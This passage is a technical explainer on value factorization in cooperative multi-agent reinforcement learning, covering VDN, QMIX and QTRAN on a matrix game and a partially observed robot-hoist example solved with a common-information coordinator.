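The best joint action is for both to play A. Suppose they try all nine joint actions equally often, and we fit the payoffs with a sum of the two members' values, minimizing squared error. The average payoff is (8 − 12 − 12)/3, or about −5.3, in row A and −4 in each of the other rows. The columns have the same averages, and the whole table averages about −4.4. The best additive fit in each cell is the row average plus the column average minus the table average.

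| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6.2 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| B | −4.9 | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| C | −4.9 | −3.6 | −3.6 |

Each member therefore ranks A last, and the fit gives its lowest value to the best joint action. When Son and colleagues trained VDN on random play for 20,000 steps, it chose C for one member and B for the other, which earns a reward of 0.

The result depends on how often the members play A. Suppose each plays A with probability p, independently of the other. A member's average reward is then 8p − 12(1 − p) = 20p − 12 for playing A and −12p for playing B or C. The additive fit ranks A first if 20p − 12 > −12p, that is, if p > 3/8. Under random play, p is 1/3, just below this threshold, so the fit does not rank A first.

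Suppose instead that the members play their current favourites 90% of the time and otherwise act at random. If both already favour A, p is about 93% and they keep favouring it. If neither does, p is about 3% and they keep avoiding it. Training can therefore settle on either answer, depending on how it starts.

### Monotonic mixing

QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, allows more ways to combine the members' values. A neural network called a mixing network calculates the team's value from them, and its weights guarantee that

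∂Q/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every member i.

So the team's value never falls when one member's value rises. A sum is the special case where each derivative is 1.

Monotonic mixing also implies IGM. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026), a paper on collaboration between language models, gives the argument. If the members start from any joint action and switch one at a time to their favourite actions, no switch lowers that member's value, so no switch lowers the team's value. The members' favourites together are therefore at least as good for the team as any other joint action, which makes them a best joint action.

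No monotonic function can match the payoffs in the game exactly, because it has to rank A and B the same way whatever the other member plays. In the game, switching from B to A raises the payoff from −12 to 8 if the other member plays A, but lowers it from 0 to −12 if the other member plays B.

In Son and colleagues' experiment, QMIX learned a value of about −8 for every joint action that included A and about 0 for the others, so it also missed the best joint action. They attribute this mistake to the monotonicity constraint, but the constraint doesn't force it. Suppose each member assigns 1 to A and 0 to the other actions, and the mixing network outputs 8 if both values are 1 and −6 otherwise. This function is monotonic, ranks the best joint action first, and fits the payoffs better than the values QMIX learned.

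| Monotonic fit | Both play A | Only one plays A | Neither plays A | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to what QMIX learned | −8 | −8 | 0 | 16² + 4 × 4² = 320 |
| Alternative | 8 | −6 | −6 | 8 × 6² = 288 |

So the failure in this game came at least partly from training, which stopped at the worse of two fits. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point* studies this kind of outcome and points out that training weights each error by how often the current policy plays the joint action, as in the calculation with p.

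### Recovering the choice without the payoffs

QTRAN, Son and colleagues' own method, drops the requirement that the members' values match the payoffs everywhere. When the members see the full state, their values must add up to the true value at the best joint action and to at least the true value everywhere else. The best joint action then still has the highest sum.

In the game, we can give each member a value of 4 for A and 0 for every other action. The values sum to 8 if both members play A, which is the true payoff, and to 0 if neither does. If only one plays A, they sum to 4, but the true payoff is −12. The members find the best joint action, but their sum overestimates the payoff by 16 when one of them makes a mistake. Son and colleagues' trained network also found the best joint action, with similar errors.

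They also tested the methods on predators that are rewarded for catching prey together and penalized if one catches it alone. With four predators and the two higher penalties, VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey. One version of QTRAN learned to cooperate at every penalty, but another never got a positive reward with four predators and the highest penalty.

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) clarifies that QTRAN's proofs show that its members satisfy IGM. They do not show, as readers commonly assume, that the method can represent every team for which suitable members exist. More recent methods often outperform QTRAN.

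*Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) removes the monotonicity constraint and analyses how the values change during training. It finds settings in which QMIX fails to learn the best joint action with or without the constraint, and contrasts them with approximately greedy exploration, in which the members mostly choose the actions with the highest current values. Experiments on matrix games and larger benchmarks support the analysis.

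*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) requires the members' separate choices to remain right when the team is unsure how its environment behaves. It proves that the conditions behind VDN, QMIX and QTRAN are each also enough to guarantee this if they hold for every environment the team considers possible.

### Members who see different things

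Better training can't help if the best joint action depends on information that the members don't share. Suppose the mining robot and the drilling robot from the first section share a hoist. Each robot independently has a load with probability 0.8 and can see only its own load. They earn a reward of 1 if exactly one of them uses the hoist and that robot has a load, and 0 otherwise.

Neither robot can tell whether the other has a load. If only the mining robot has one, it should use the hoist, so IGM requires it to favour the hoist whenever it has a load. The same is true of the drilling robot. But when both have loads, both will then use the hoist and earn nothing, so no individual values can satisfy IGM in every situation here.

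*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) describes a method from control theory that replaces the joint action with a joint choice of rules. An imagined coordinator, who knows only the information that all the members share, chooses a rule for each member that maps the member's private information to an action. Each member then applies its rule to its private information.

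Each robot can follow one of four rules: always use the hoist, never use it, use it if loaded, or use it if empty. The coordinator therefore has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of rules to choose from. If both robots use the hoist when loaded, they succeed with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If the mining robot uses it when loaded and the drilling robot never does, they succeed with probability 0.8, and no other pair does better. A controller that could see both loads would succeed with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, so the lack of shared information lowers the team's probability of success by 0.16.

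The coordinator can learn from anything that both members observe. Suppose both robots followed the rule "use it if loaded" and jammed the hoist. The robots and the coordinator now know that both robots have loads. The coordinator can then tell one robot to use the hoist and the other to wait, and they are certain to succeed.

*Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) explains how introducing a coordinator turns a team problem into one with a single decision-maker. The coordinator chooses the rules the members follow, so standard methods for one controller can find the best policy for the whole team. This works for teams that share part of their history, including teams whose members learn each other's observations after a delay.

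The team doesn't need an actual coordinator, because the coordinator's choices depend only on information that all members share. Each member can calculate those choices alone, as long as all members break ties in the same way. But the number of rules grows quickly with the number of possible private observations. A member with two actions and ten possible private observations has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules, so with two such members there are more than a million pairs of rules to choose from at every step.
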